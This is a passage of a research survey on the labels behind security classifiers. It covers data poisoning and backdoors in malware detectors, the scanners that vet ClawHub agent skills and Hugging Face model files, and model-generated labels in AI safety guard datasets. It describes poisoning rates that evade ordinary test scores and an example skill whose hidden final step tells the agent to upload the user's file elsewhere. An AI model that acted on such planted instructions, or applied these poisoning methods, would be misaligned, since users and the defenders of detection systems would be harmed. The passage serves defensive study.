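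The researchers did not upload enough apps to poison a real dataset, so they simulated the next stage by changing training data themselves. They used about 40,000 apps and five detectors built on three sets of features. In one experiment, they tried to damage the detectors' general performance by mislabelling harmless apps equal to 1% of the training set. With the false alarm rate held to 0.1%, the neural network's detection rate fell from 54.9% to 43.3%. Lan and colleagues describe this attack as denial of service, but it did little harm to the other four detectors, which each lost less than four points, a smaller change than their usual variation between training runs.

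Targeted poisoning needed far fewer examples. To target TikTok, the researchers added five slightly different versions of its feature record to the training set, all labelled malicious. These made up about 0.015% of the set. With false alarms held to 1%, four of the five detectors flagged the real TikTok app in all ten runs, and the fifth flagged it in eight. Overall detection rates hardly changed.

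The result depended on where the developer set the detector's cut-off. With false alarms held to 0.1%, the same five records caused three of the detectors to flag TikTok in 60% to 90% of runs, but never caused the other two to do so. One detector did not flag TikTok at this setting even with 1,000 records. TikTok was the only target, so the experiment gives little idea of how easily other apps would be misjudged.

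#### Thirteen engines and eight detectors

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, assumed an attacker with less knowledge and a wider aim. The attacker can submit Windows programs to a labelling service and see the verdicts, but knows nothing about the detector, its features or its training data. It tries to make detectors pass chosen malware and flag chosen harmless programs.

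The researchers used 241,070 files and ran 13 antivirus engines in their laboratory instead of using an aggregation service. They labeled a file "malicious" if any engine flagged it. They trained eight detectors of very different kinds, including ones that read raw bytes, program structure, or images made from a program's code. The targets were 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs that every clean detector had judged correctly.

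With about 100 poisoned files per target, the detectors misjudged 92.08% of targets on average, and individual detectors ranged from 86.67% to 100%. With five files per target, the average was still 56.25%. When Microsoft Defender alone supplied the labels, the detectors misjudged 97.92% of targets with about 100 files per target, so adding 12 more engines reduced the attacker's success by only about six percentage points.

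The poisoned share of 0.06% that Yang, Wang and colleagues give is for one target. The attack on all 60 targets poisoned about 3.7% of the training data. In two separate single-target tests, one with the ransomware WannaCry and one with a component of Kaspersky's scanner, all eight detectors misjudged the target at 0.06%. Two programs are too few to establish how often so little poisoning would succeed.

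### Why ordinary test scores miss the damage

The eight clean detectors had an average F1 score of 97.43% on an ordinary test set. After poisoning, the average never fell below 97.28%. A developer would probably attribute a 0.15-point drop to normal variation between training runs.

The scores hardly moved because the 60 targets were a small fraction of the test set, which held about 48,200 files. A detector that misclassified every target and nothing else would lose only about 0.12 percentage points of accuracy (60 / 48,200). An attack on one program would lower accuracy by about 0.002 points.

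Backdoors can be even less visible, because ordinary test files do not contain the trigger. In the *Jigsaw Puzzle* experiments, F1 stayed between 0.923 and 0.928, against 0.926 for the clean detector. Only clumsy poisoning shows up in these scores. When D'Onghia's label-controlling attacker tried to maximise the backdoor's effect, accuracy on clean files fell by 4.4 points for AvastNet and 7.4 points for MalConv. A more cautious version of the attack did not lower the detection rate and still let through about 80% of the triggered malware.

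A developer can look for targeted poisoning by testing important programs separately. A curated test set like the one Bursztein recommended for Gmail would reveal an attack on TikTok if it included TikTok, but it would miss attacks on programs left out of the set and backdoors whose triggers the developer does not know.

### From the laboratory to a real training set

The two attacks on label sources differ in how realistic they are. Yang, Wang and colleagues submitted 30 altered harmless programs and 30 altered malicious ones to VirusTotal, along with the originals. Altering the harmless programs raised their average number of flags from zero to 25.9. A builder using any common threshold would probably label most of the altered versions malicious.

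The average number of flags on the malicious programs fell from 52.4 to 29.4, which is still far above any common threshold, and EMBER2024 requires zero flags to label a file benign. The experiment with 13 engines shows that malware could be mislabelled as benign in the laboratory, but the VirusTotal check did not reproduce this. The researchers suggest that changes aimed at more engines might succeed, but they did not test that.

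The laboratory's labelling rule also made it as hard as possible to get malware labelled benign and as easy as possible to get a harmless file labelled malicious. One flag made a file malicious, so the attacker had to deceive all 13 engines for the first aim but only one for the second. The VirusTotal result partly makes up for the rule's leniency towards the second aim, but it covers only 30 files. The engines may also behave differently in the laboratory and on VirusTotal, as Zhu and colleagues found for desktop products.

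None of these studies tested the whole path from an upload to a harmed detector. The researchers placed the poisoned examples in the training sets themselves, whereas a real attacker would depend on a builder choosing them. Yang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that builders may check where files came from, remove duplicates, rescan files later or review them by hand, but they did not measure how any of these steps would affect the attack. It is unknown, for example, how many of the false flags would have lasted until a rescan 30 days later, as in EMBER2024.

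If a builder drew files at random from VirusTotal's two million or more daily samples, an attacker would need to upload about 1,200 files a day throughout the collection period to make up 0.06% of the files drawn. To reach the 3.7% used in the 60-target experiment, the attacker would need about 74,000 a day. A builder who collects only certain kinds of file, or uses a much smaller source, would be easier to reach, so these figures show how much the sampling method matters more than how hard every attack would be.

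The targets in the 60-program experiment came from the test set, which the researchers kept separate from the training data. A real training set would often include correctly labelled copies of a widely used program, and these would work against the poisoned copies. It is uncertain how much they would weaken the attack, since correctly labelled malware only slightly weakened the *Jigsaw Puzzle* backdoors.

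This kind of training-data poisoning is not publicly known to have harmed any production malware detector. None of the studies reports such a case, and neither the MITRE case nor Microsoft's 2013 incident shows that a trained model was damaged. This is only modest reassurance, because a vendor that relied on ordinary test scores could have a poisoned detector without noticing.

### Defences that worked in part

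Several defences try to remove poisoned examples before training. Severi and colleagues had their best result with an isolation forest, a method that looks for examples unlike the rest. For two of the three attack strategies, it removed all 6,000 poisoned files, along with about 11,000 to 15,000 clean ones, and the detector went back to recognising at least 99% of triggered malware. Against the stealthiest strategy, whose files resembled ordinary harmless programs, it found only about 200 of the 6,000. The isolation forest worked only when the defender restricted the search to the 32 most important features.

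The attacks on label sources were harder to filter. Yang, Wang and colleagues tried six defences, and the most effective reduced average attack success with 13 engines from 92.08% to 82.14%. Five of the six removed the most suspicious 5% of examples from each class. Only 3.7% of all examples were poisoned, so a filter that ranked the poisoned files as most suspicious could have removed them all.

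The sixth defence split the training data into five parts, trained a separate model on each, and combined their predictions by voting. This did little good, perhaps because splitting the data at random leaves about the same share of poisoned data in every part. For one detector, the attack succeeded slightly more often with this defence than without it.

Lan and colleagues tested a method that compares each example's label with those of its nearest neighbours and removes the ones that disagree. Poisoned versions of the same app are close neighbours with the same wrong label, so their labels agree with one another, much as copied antivirus verdicts do. The defence had almost no effect when the researchers held false alarms to 1%. At 0.1% it sometimes stopped the attack, but it reduced one detector's malware detection rate from 62.6% to about 15%, a loss few developers would accept.

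Other defences repair the detector after training. D'Onghia and colleagues removed their simple backdoors by retraining the networks on a small clean dataset. They did not report the same success against the more sophisticated backdoor, which also evaded two detection methods, MNTD and STRIP.

*PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) presents a repair method for stronger backdoors. In a backdoored neural network, some neurons respond very differently to malware with and without the trigger. The method estimates which neurons the backdoor depends on, then retrains the network on clean files while pushing those neurons in the opposite direction from normal learning. The defender does not need to know the trigger.

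Nguyen and colleagues tested PBP against the Severi and *Jigsaw Puzzle* backdoors, using Windows and Android files. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, PBP reduced attack success from 100% to almost zero. In their 2025 slides, they report that other retraining methods left attack success above 90%, and that PBP remained effective as the amount of poisoned or clean data varied.

This is the strongest defensive result in these studies, but PBP applies to neural networks, so it would not repair a decision-tree detector such as LightGBM. It also needs files that the defender has good reason to believe are clean. For a training set of 600,000 files, 1% is 6,000 files, and taking them from the same public feed could reintroduce poisoned files. The tests covered backdoors with a trigger, so they do not show that PBP would correct a detector that had learned to misclassify a particular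 program.

*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) describes a defence that does not require a separate clean dataset or a particular type of model. It reduced attack success in several scenarios while keeping false alarms low, so it may suit developers who cannot meet PBP's conditions.

The more promising measures against attacks on the label source act before training. Yang, Wang and colleagues recommend recording each file's provenance, limiting the number or weight of near-identical files, and examining files whose labels change abruptly or lie near a threshold. Lan and colleagues suggest looking for nearly identical apps with conflicting labels and adding the neglected parts of an app to the detector's features. They also note that altering an app invalidates its developer's digital signature, so vendors can recognise the genuine version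 of some apps.

These measures address how the attacks work, but neither team tested them. Both teams' results suggest that a limit on near-identical files would have to be very strict. Five poisoned files per target fooled Yang and Wang's detectors more than half the time, and five records made most of Lan's detectors flag TikTok.

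## Scanner verdicts on AI agent skills and model files

The poisoning experiments used ordinary programs and documents. Scanner verdicts now also help label AI agent skills, which give an agent new abilities, and files that contain trained models. The websites that distribute these skills and files combine antivirus results with results from newer scanners, some of which use language models. One website has published its combined verdicts as a training dataset.

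### Skills and the ClawHub registry

An agent skill is a folder of instructions for an AI agent. Its main file, SKILL.md, explains in ordinary language how to do a task, and the folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. An agent using the skill follows the instructions with its own access to files, commands and accounts, so a skill can do harm without containing any code. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step tells the agent to upload the user's file to an outside address, supposedly for validation.

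ClawHub is the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that its listings grew from 33,399 to 65,175 skills in 91 days that spring. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, cite an outside audit that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub and later raised the count to 824 as the registry grew.

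In February 2026, OpenClaw began sending every published skill to VirusTotal. According to OpenClaw's announcement, the deciding verdict came from Code Insight, VirusTotal's language-model feature, rather than from the antivirus engines. ClawHub blocked skills that Code Insight called malicious and put a warning on those it called suspicious. It automatically approved those called benign, even though the announcement told users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe".

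ClawHub now runs three scanners on each skill:

- VirusTotal.
- Static analysis, which searches the skill's text and code for risky patterns, such as exposed passwords, without running anything.
- SkillSpector, made by NVIDIA, which combines fixed rules with a language model and looks for risks such as hidden instructions or more access than the task needs.

A fourth system, ClawScan, reads all three results and gives the final verdict of "clean", "suspicious" or "malicious". ClawScan is itself a language model.

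### Few shared flags

Koc and colleagues published the results for 67,453 skills as they stood on 31 May 2026. They counted a skill as flagged if a scanner labeled it suspicious or malicious.

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31,853 | 47.22% |
| SkillSpector only | 26,527 | 39.33% |
| VirusTotal only | 1,821 | 2.70% |
| Static analysis only | 805 | 1.19% |
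| SkillSpector and static analysis | 3,043 | 4.51% |
| SkillSpector and VirusTotal | 2,818 | 4.18% |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 118 | 0.17% |
| All three | 468 | 0.69% |

Of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.045 and 0.082 for the three pairs of scanners.

Differences in how often the scanners flag skills explain part of their low agreement. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills and VirusTotal only 7.75%, so their kappa would have been only about 0.16 even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal flagged. Comparing VirusTotal with static analysis is more informative because they flagged similar shares of skills (7.75% and 6.57%). Their kappa could have reached about 0.91, but it was 0.054. They both flagged 586 skills, compared with about 343 expected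 from two unrelated scanners with the same flag rates. The lack of agreement therefore does not depend on SkillSpector's high flag rate.

The scanners also differed in which final verdicts their flags went with:

| Final verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Static analysis flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
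| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

Most "suspicious" verdicts coincided with a SkillSpector flag, and most "malicious" ones with a VirusTotal flag. Koc and colleagues explain that antivirus engines look for malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector examines what a skill's instructions allow an agent to do. One skill they describe handles sensitive health data and account credentials. SkillSpector gave it the highest possible risk score, but the final verdict was "clean" because the skill openly did what it claimed to do.

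Oddly, though, SkillSpector flagged clean skills almost five times as often as malicious ones. A difference in purpose could explain why it missed malware, but not why it flagged malicious skills less often than clean ones. Missing results may be part of the reason, because Koc and colleagues counted a missing result as no flag. SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills, about six times the number of malicious skills, and their totals don't show how many of the 206 malicious skills it examined.

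ClawScan judged 50 skills malicious that no scanner had flagged, based on other information such as the skill's origin and moderation history. Some of these verdicts also reflected policy. One skill, for example, openly promoted ways for automated browsers to avoid detection by websites. A registry can reasonably refuse to distribute such a skill even if it doesn't harm the person who installs it.

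### How a scan becomes a training label

One entry in the dataset is a skill that removes the background from pictures. Hugging Face's *ClawHub Security Signals*, the page that hosts the data, gives the result of each step:

1. VirusTotal's status for the skill was "suspicious", although none of the 66 antivirus engines had flagged it.
2. Static analysis found nothing.
3. SkillSpector gave the skill a risk score of 0 out of 100.
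4. ClawScan, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, returned "clean" with medium confidence, but advised users to review an installer before running it.
5. OpenClaw placed the entry in the training split, where "clean" is the answer that a new classifier learns to give.

The first step shows that a verdict credited to VirusTotal can have an unclear source. Koc and colleagues describe VirusTotal's contribution as evidence from antivirus engines and reputation services. But no engine flagged this skill, so its "suspicious" status probably came from Code Insight, which uses a language model. Such cases may be common, since 4,643 of VirusTotal's flags in Xiong and Zhang's later data were "suspicious" and only 210 were "malicious". A builder who treats a VirusTotal flag as the combined result of some seventy engines may often be relying on the output of one language model.

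The "clean" label has a similar problem because the engines behind it returned "undetected", which VirusTotal defines as no opinion. According to the dataset's column summary, no engine returned "harmless" for any skill.

Another training entry has a "clean" verdict with low confidence. GPT-5.5 explained that it had received no malicious signal, but that the skill was missing from its workspace. A classifier trained on the verdict column alone would learn from this entry as if GPT-5.5 had read the skill and found it harmless. Low-confidence verdicts make up only 0.4% of the dataset.

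Koc and colleagues call the verdicts silver labels, note that GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of them, and ask users not to treat them as ground truth. The corpus includes skills that people have confirmed as malicious, but this first release leaves out the human labels.

The dataset is already split for training, with 47,262 skills for training, 10,076 for validation, 6,747 for testing and 3,368 held out for a further evaluation. Koc and colleagues suggest using it to build models that sort skills by risk. In *A Practical Guide to Analyzing ClawHub Security Signals and Predicting ClawScan Verdicts*, Hassan already trains a simple classifier on the skills' text and the scanners' numerical results.

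GPT-5.5 also labelled the test skills, so a high score on the test split would show that such a classifier predicts GPT-5.5's verdicts well, but not that those verdicts are right. If the classifier also receives the scanners' results, it can score well by learning how much weight GPT-5.5 gives to each scanner.

A developer who wants only two classes also has to decide whether to count "suspicious" skills as unsafe. The dataset has 206 unsafe skills if only "malicious" ones count, and 25,710 if "suspicious" ones do too. Koc and colleagues intended "suspicious" to mean that someone should review the skill before trusting it, so neither choice preserves its meaning.

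### What human reviewers found

Xiong and Zhang compared the verdicts of ClawHub's scanners with human judgments. They wanted reviewers to read the exact version of each skill the scanners had examined, but they could match the files with certainty for only 276 skills. They sampled 180 of these, 80 with at least one flag and 100 with none.

Two annotators, one with seven years' experience and the other with five, labelled all 180 skills without seeing the scanners' output. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final label for each skill. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person should review, which is a broader test than whether it is malicious. They flagged 69 and passed 111.

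Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent all 276 skills:

| Scanner | Sensitivity: share of concerning skills it flagged | Precision: share of its flags that people upheld | Specificity: share of other skills it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61.06% | 67.40% | 81.28% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 74.84% | 95.38% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% | 84.54% |

These rates imply that about 39% of the pool deserved a flag. Among the items VirusTotal flagged, the share was only about 51%, a rough estimate with a 95% interval from 39% to 63%. A builder could therefore learn little from a VirusTotal flag about whether a reviewer would be concerned.

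Human reviewers found a concern in 24.16% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. By their standard, a builder who labelled all of these skills "safe" would have mislabelled nearly one in four.

Xiong and Zhang conclude that neither a single scanner nor a majority vote can stand in for ground truth. They do not report the accuracy of a majority vote, but their figures imply that it would have missed more of the concerning skills than the language-model scanner did alone. Any two of the three scanners must include VirusTotal or static analysis, so a majority vote can catch only skills that at least one of those two flags. Together, those two caught at most 21.67% + 25.11%, or about 47%, of the concerning skills.

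A threshold of one flag would have done only slightly better. About 107 of the 276 skills deserved a flag, but about 37 of those had none, so this threshold would have caught about 65% of them. Only about 57% of the skills with at least one flag deserved one.

These rates may not hold for other skills, because the pool is less than 0.5% of the registry and Xiong and Zhang chose it because its files were traceable. The pool is still the best available evidence on ClawHub's labels, since the reviewers' judgments did not depend on the scanners.

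### Flags that disappear in context

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) used a different check and gave a much more favourable picture of flagged skills. The study covered 238,180 skills collected from three marketplaces and GitHub in early 2026. The marketplaces' own reports marked 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, 23.0% on Skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory.

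Scanners also disagreed on Skills.sh. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills, and 8,402 skills received at least one flag. Of these, 72% were flagged by just one scanner, and only 33 skills were flagged by all five. About 19% of skills had a flag, but 46% of projects contained at least one flagged skill, as did 61% of projects with widely installed skills. A project with many skills has more chances to trigger a false alarm, just as a file scanned by more engines is more likely to reach a threshold of one flag.

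Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many flags were wrong because scanners read each skill without the project it belonged to. A skill that logs in to a cloud service may look dangerous alone but make sense in a project built for managing that service. For 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged, they used a language model to compare the skill with parts of its project's documentation and code. Only 15 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious.

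That figure does not estimate how many flagged skills are malicious. The 15 cases are those in which the project as a whole looked suspicious, so a harmful skill inside an otherwise respectable project could have passed. The language model also read only a few hundred lines from each project, and an attacker can write reassuring documentation.

Two researchers manually reviewed only 18 of the flagged projects and judged all of them benign. If the sample was random, that result is still compatible with up to about 15% of the flagged projects being harmful. There is good evidence that most of these flags were false alarms, but much weaker evidence that 99.5% were.

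Xiong and Zhang's reviewers upheld more than half of the flagged skills in their pool, which seems to contradict this, but they counted any concern worth reviewing, including carelessness with private data, whereas Holzbauer and colleagues looked for signs of a malicious project. The skills also differed. Holzbauer and colleagues left ClawHub out of the context check because its skills have no linked GitHub project, so the 0.52% doesn't cover ClawHub's flags.

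### Why VirusTotal's flag rate fell

The three studies of ClawHub report very different flag rates for VirusTotal, while the rates for the registry's language-model scanner are fairly close:

| Study | Date of data | VirusTotal flagged | Language-model scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holzbauer and colleagues | March 2026 | 36.2% of 12,213 | 41.9% of 14,244 |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May 2026 | 7.75% of 67,453 | 38.1% of 67,453 (ClawScan) |
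| Xiong and Zhang | 22 June 2026 | about 7.8% of 61,990 | about 37% of 61,990 |

Koc and colleagues counted skills without a current VirusTotal result as unflagged, but these made up 2.7% of the total, too few to explain the fall.

The skills themselves may have changed. In March, 44.1% of ClawHub's skills contained at least one script, while only about 10% of those in the May dataset contained code files, although the two studies may have counted differently. Text-only skills give antivirus engines less to detect. ClawHub also blocks skills with malicious verdicts and bans their publishers, which would remove some flagged skills from later snapshots.

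These changes probably do not account for the whole difference. VirusTotal flagged 4,421 skills in March and 5,225 in May, while the collection grew by about 50,000. If every skill flagged in March had kept its flag, only about 800 of the added skills, or 1.6%, could have been flagged. That would be a drop from more than one in three to one in sixty within three months. The language-model scanner's rate hardly changed over the same period, so its results do not suggest that the new skills were much safer.

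A change in Code Insight, or in how ClawHub turned its output into a status, could have had a larger effect. This is a guess, because none of the studies scanned the same skills on both dates. A VirusTotal flag from March may not mean the same thing as one from May, which matters when merging data from different months.

### Model files on Hugging Face

People also share trained models as files, most often through Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than two million of them. Some file formats can run code when a user loads the model, so a model file can carry malware. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files, and since October 2025 it has also displayed VirusTotal's results beside theirs, according to VirusTotal (2025). OpenClaw says these results come from looking up each file's fingerprint in VirusTotal's database. This can find known malware, but a file that VirusTotal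 has never received would have no match.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested four of Hugging Face's other scanners with the company's permission. They uploaded harmless models and models that would run unwanted code. Two of the harmful files used a format called skops, which none of the four scanners supported. One scanner reported "not a pickle" (a different file format), another reported "not a model", and the remaining two reported "No issue". Hugging Face combined these answers into the label "Safe".

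Hugging Face displayed the most severe verdict from any scanner, which is a threshold of one. This helped with another harmful file, which only one scanner recognised, but it also marked two harmless models "Unsafe" because one scanner had wrongly given them that label. A second scanner had wrongly called both models "Suspicious". No threshold could have helped with the skops files, because the scanners couldn't read them and this was mistakenly treated as evidence that the files were safe.

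In a survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models said they would be more comfortable loading a shared model if the website had built-in scanners.

#### A perfect score on half the files

In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) measured how much unanswered cases can distort a scanner's score. They built test files with known labels, covering 70 malicious and 65 benign types, and ran three open-source scanners on them. ModelScan classified only 67 of the 135 types, but it classified all 67 correctly, so its F1 score was 100%.

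Of the types the scanner left undecided, 48 were malicious. With the same scanner output, a builder who treated "no decision" as "safe" would have caught only 22 of the 70 malicious types, and the F1 score would have fallen from 100% to about 48%.

The other two scanners made the opposite error. ModelAudit gave a decision on every case and caught all 70 malicious types, but it flagged 60 of the 65 benign ones. Fickling flagged all 50 benign types it gave a decision on. Both tools flagged files because they could run code, but the correct labels recorded whether the files did harm. A two-out-of-three vote would have caught every malicious type and wrongly flagged the 50 benign types that Fickling flagged, because both scanners applied the stricter standard.

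These were artificial files in a few related formats, so the error rates may not hold for real uploads. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) studied real ones. Its tool, ModelShield, runs each model and monitors what it does to the computer. It found 41 malicious models among 105,000 that users had uploaded to Hugging Face in about six weeks. Four ordinary scanners, which inspect files without running them, caught between 29% and 93% of the 41. One of the malicious models had been available for three days and downloaded 108 times without being flagged by any of Hugging Face's scanners.

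The comparison favours ModelShield because it had found all 41 models itself. Ali and Case therefore also ran the ordinary scanners on 10,000 of the models and checked every flag by hand. The scanners flagged 565 models, of which eight were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of those eight. If one scanner's flag were enough to label a model malicious, about 99% of those labels in this sample would have been wrong.

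A scanner's detection rate on one collection was a poor guide to its rate on another. Fickling caught 80% of the 41 real malicious models but only two of 84 in an older public test set, mainly because it could not read the file formats used there. One file labelled malicious in that test set contained no harmful code, and 16 others only printed text. Whether those 16 deserve the label depends on whether "malicious" means unauthorised code or actual harm.

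### Failing scanners or different questions

When scanners disagree this much, some may be failing at a common task, or they may have been built for different tasks. Koc and colleagues favour the second explanation. So does OpenClaw, which wrote in a post about the dataset that it had expected the results to overlap and did not think any individual scanner was at fault. Both have an interest in that conclusion, because Koc and his co-authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which is responsible for the registry, and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector.

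Their main evidence that the scanners perform different tasks is that VirusTotal's flags accompany "malicious" verdicts from ClawScan, while SkillSpector's accompany "suspicious" ones. This evidence is weakened because ClawScan's input included the scanners' results. SkillSpector's results in the dataset are only "clean" or "suspicious", and ClawHub treats SkillSpector's findings as advice. A language model that followed these conventions would produce part of this pattern even if the scanners performed the same task. The warnings from ModelAudit and Fickling are better evidence of different tasks, since Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues knew the correct labels and could identify what had triggered the warnings.

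Xiong and Zhang's results are hard to explain by different tasks alone. VirusTotal looks mainly for malware, while the human reviewers flagged every kind of concern, so VirusTotal should miss many of the skills they flagged. But the reviewers should also have flagged the malware that VirusTotal found, and they saw no reason for concern in about half of the skills it had flagged. Unless they overlooked a good deal of malware, many of VirusTotal's flags were wrong.

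Yang, Ying and colleagues found failures unrelated to a scanner's purpose. They ran one scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, on the same skills with two different language models, and its F1 score was 0.79 with one and 0.16 with the other. They also found that some scanners flagged access to passwords without checking whether the skill needed it, while others detected a real threat but dismissed it in a later review step. Rewriting the instructions for another scanner, skill-vetter, improved its average score in eight of nine tests, by up to 22.7 percentage points.

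The same researchers found that differing definitions also explain part of the disagreement. They reread two collections of real skills that earlier studies had labelled malicious, and confirmed the label for 95 of 157 skills in one and 148 of 193 in the other. They called a skill malicious only if its author seemed to intend harm. They called it "risky" if it had a legitimate purpose but could still cause damage, and "suspicious" if they could not determine its purpose.

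Yang, Ying and colleagues then excluded the risky and suspicious skills from their tests because the scanners do not separate those categories. Among the remaining skills, the best scanner missed 7.0% of the malicious ones and flagged 6.3% of the benign ones. These rates are far better than those Xiong and Zhang measured, but they come from different scanners and mostly artificial skills, and they exclude the real skills that were hardest to label. ClawHub's scanners have to classify those skills too, and ClawScan put more than a third of the registry in its own "suspicious" category.

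## Labels behind AI safety filters and monitors

Almost all of the labels in ClawHub's dataset come from one language model. Guard models often rely on language models for their labels too. Their developers also reuse one another's datasets, so one model's labels can affect several later classifiers.

### WildGuard's labels and their reuse

GPT-4 supplied most of the labels in WildGuardTrain, which Zaratiana and colleagues used unchanged to train GLiGuard. Rao and colleagues checked 500 items and found that GPT-4's labels matched the annotators' majority vote 95% of the time on whether a reply was a refusal, but only 82% of the time on whether it was harmful. If the 82% rate holds for all 35,642 synthetic pairs of prompts and replies, most annotators would reject the harm label on about 6,400 replies. Not all of these would be labeling errors by GPT-4, because the annotators themselves agreed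 only moderately about which replies were harmful.

OpenAI's moderation service, which labelled the prompts from real conversations, marked 944 of them harmful and 944 benign. It mainly covers hate, harassment, violence, self-harm and sexual content, whereas WildGuard's harm categories also include breaches of privacy and misinformation. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) report that the service had an F1 score of only 0.121 on WildGuard's test prompts. Many of those prompts disguise a harmful request, so the service probably did better on ordinary conversations. Even so, its "benign" label may only mean that a prompt fell outside its list of harms.

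WildGuard's test labels have a firmer basis, since three people judged each item. Rao and colleagues then ran GPT-4 on the test set and inspected the items where it disagreed with the annotators. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but nobody rechecked the items where GPT-4 and the annotators had made the same one. Any corrections could only move the test labels closer to GPT-4's labels, which were also used to train WildGuard.

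GLiGuard classifies a prompt as unsafe if either its safety prediction or its predicted harm category indicates harm. According to Zaratiana and colleagues, this rule raised the score on two sets of plainly harmful prompts by 3.2 and 4.3 points and lowered it by 4.0 points on OpenAI's moderation test set. The two predictions are not fully independent, because any harmful prompt that GPT-4 marked as safe also has the wrong category in the training data.

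Other developers have reused the same data. In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) trained small guard models partly on portions of the WildGuard and Aegis 2.0 training sets. They also describe AprielGuard and PolyGuard, two other guard models that draw on WildGuard's data. PolyGuard's training corpus has 1.91 million samples in 17 languages.

### Human and model labels in Aegis 2.0

Aegis 2.0, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, contains 34,248 samples. Ghosh and colleagues list its training set as human-labelled. Humans did label the conversations, but they did not produce every label that a classifier learns from.

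Twelve annotators labeled the conversations, with at least three verdicts per conversation, and agreed about 74% of the time. If that figure is raw agreement on "safe" or "unsafe", and the verdicts were split evenly between the two, kappa would be about 0.48, close to the values for WildGuard's annotators.

Training a guard model requires separate labels for the prompt and the reply, so Ghosh and colleagues had to derive them from verdicts on whole conversations. They labeled each prompt with the majority verdict on its conversation, which explains the "unsafe" labels that Zaratiana and colleagues found on harmless fragments.

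If the annotators had called a conversation safe, the reply counted as safe too. If they had called it unsafe, the reason might have been the prompt alone, and the reply might have been a proper refusal, so a jury of three language models labeled the reply by majority vote. Adding the jury's labels to the training data raised a classifier's F1 score for harmful replies from 0.511 to 0.753 on WildGuard's test set and from 0.521 to 0.789 on XSTest, a set that includes harmless requests that look dangerous.

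WildGuard's licence prevented Ghosh and colleagues from using it to label the replies, so they chose the jury models and instructions whose verdicts correlated best with WildGuard's. This selection would have favoured a jury that shared WildGuard's mistakes, so some of GPT-4's errors could have reached Aegis 2.0 through WildGuard and then the jury.

The published scores offer a rough test of whether this happened. WildGuard beat Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, by about 18 points on Aegis 2.0's replies but by only about 5 on its prompts, which people labeled. That difference would be suspicious on its own, but WildGuard also led by 16.5 points on the human-labeled replies in BeaverTails, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). WildGuard therefore seems to be better than Llama Guard 3 at judging replies in general, and its lead on Aegis 2.0 needs no special explanation.

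### Relabelling with language models

The Qwen Team, part of the Chinese company Alibaba, trained its guard models on more than 1.19 million samples. People labelled some of them, and the team used its own language models to label the rest and refine the whole set:

1. Several Qwen models voted on each unlabelled sample. A small hand-labelled set guided how the team combined their votes.
2. The team split the data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, one that leaned towards "unsafe" and one that leaned towards "safe". Each pair then judged the other half, and samples on which the two classifiers conflicted became "controversial".
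3. The team split the data again and used models trained on one half to correct the labels in the other, with a larger Qwen model as teacher.

The first step achieved an F1 score above 0.9 on hand-labelled samples. If half the samples are unsafe, about one label in ten can still be wrong at a score of 0.9. The later steps may have removed some of these errors, but another Qwen model is a poor check on mistakes that Qwen models share.

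The team also translated samples into 15 more languages and checked the quality of the translations. But even an accurate translation of a mislabelled sample has the same wrong label, so one error could appear in 16 languages.

*DT-Guard* starts from 1,918,565 existing samples and compares each label with a new one from GLM-5.1, a large language model. If the labels match, the sample stays without further checks. If they differ, GLM-5.1 judges the sample three more times. If all three runs support changing the label, experts either confirm the change or remove the sample. If the runs split, the sample is labeled "Borderline".

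Samples with matching labels are the weak point, because no one reviews a mistake that GLM-5.1 shares with the original labeller. Suppose the original labels and GLM-5.1's labels are each wrong on 10% of samples. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of samples, and 1.2% of the matching labels are wrong. If GLM-5.1 repeats half of the original errors, 5.6% of the matching labels are wrong. A developer could not tell from the agreement rate that the second case is worse, because the labels would match on 90% of samples, compared with 82% in the first case.

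The process kept 1,121,574 samples before a final balancing step. According to the published description, it dropped the samples for which experts had rejected a change. Experts would have had to reject nearly 800,000 changes by hand, so other filters probably removed many of those samples.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* trains a classifier, LR-Guard, on a dataset's labels and a teacher model's output. Where the two disagree, training uses the dataset's label instead of the teacher's final answer. This protects LR-Guard from the teacher's mistakes but preserves the dataset's. Without outside evidence, a developer can't know whether this does less harm than favoring the teacher's answer.

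### The path of one wrong label

Suppose GPT-4 wrongly marked a harmful reply in WildGuardTrain as safe. Under the published procedures, the error could spread in several ways:

- GLiGuard's training set takes the label unchanged and adds the category "benign".
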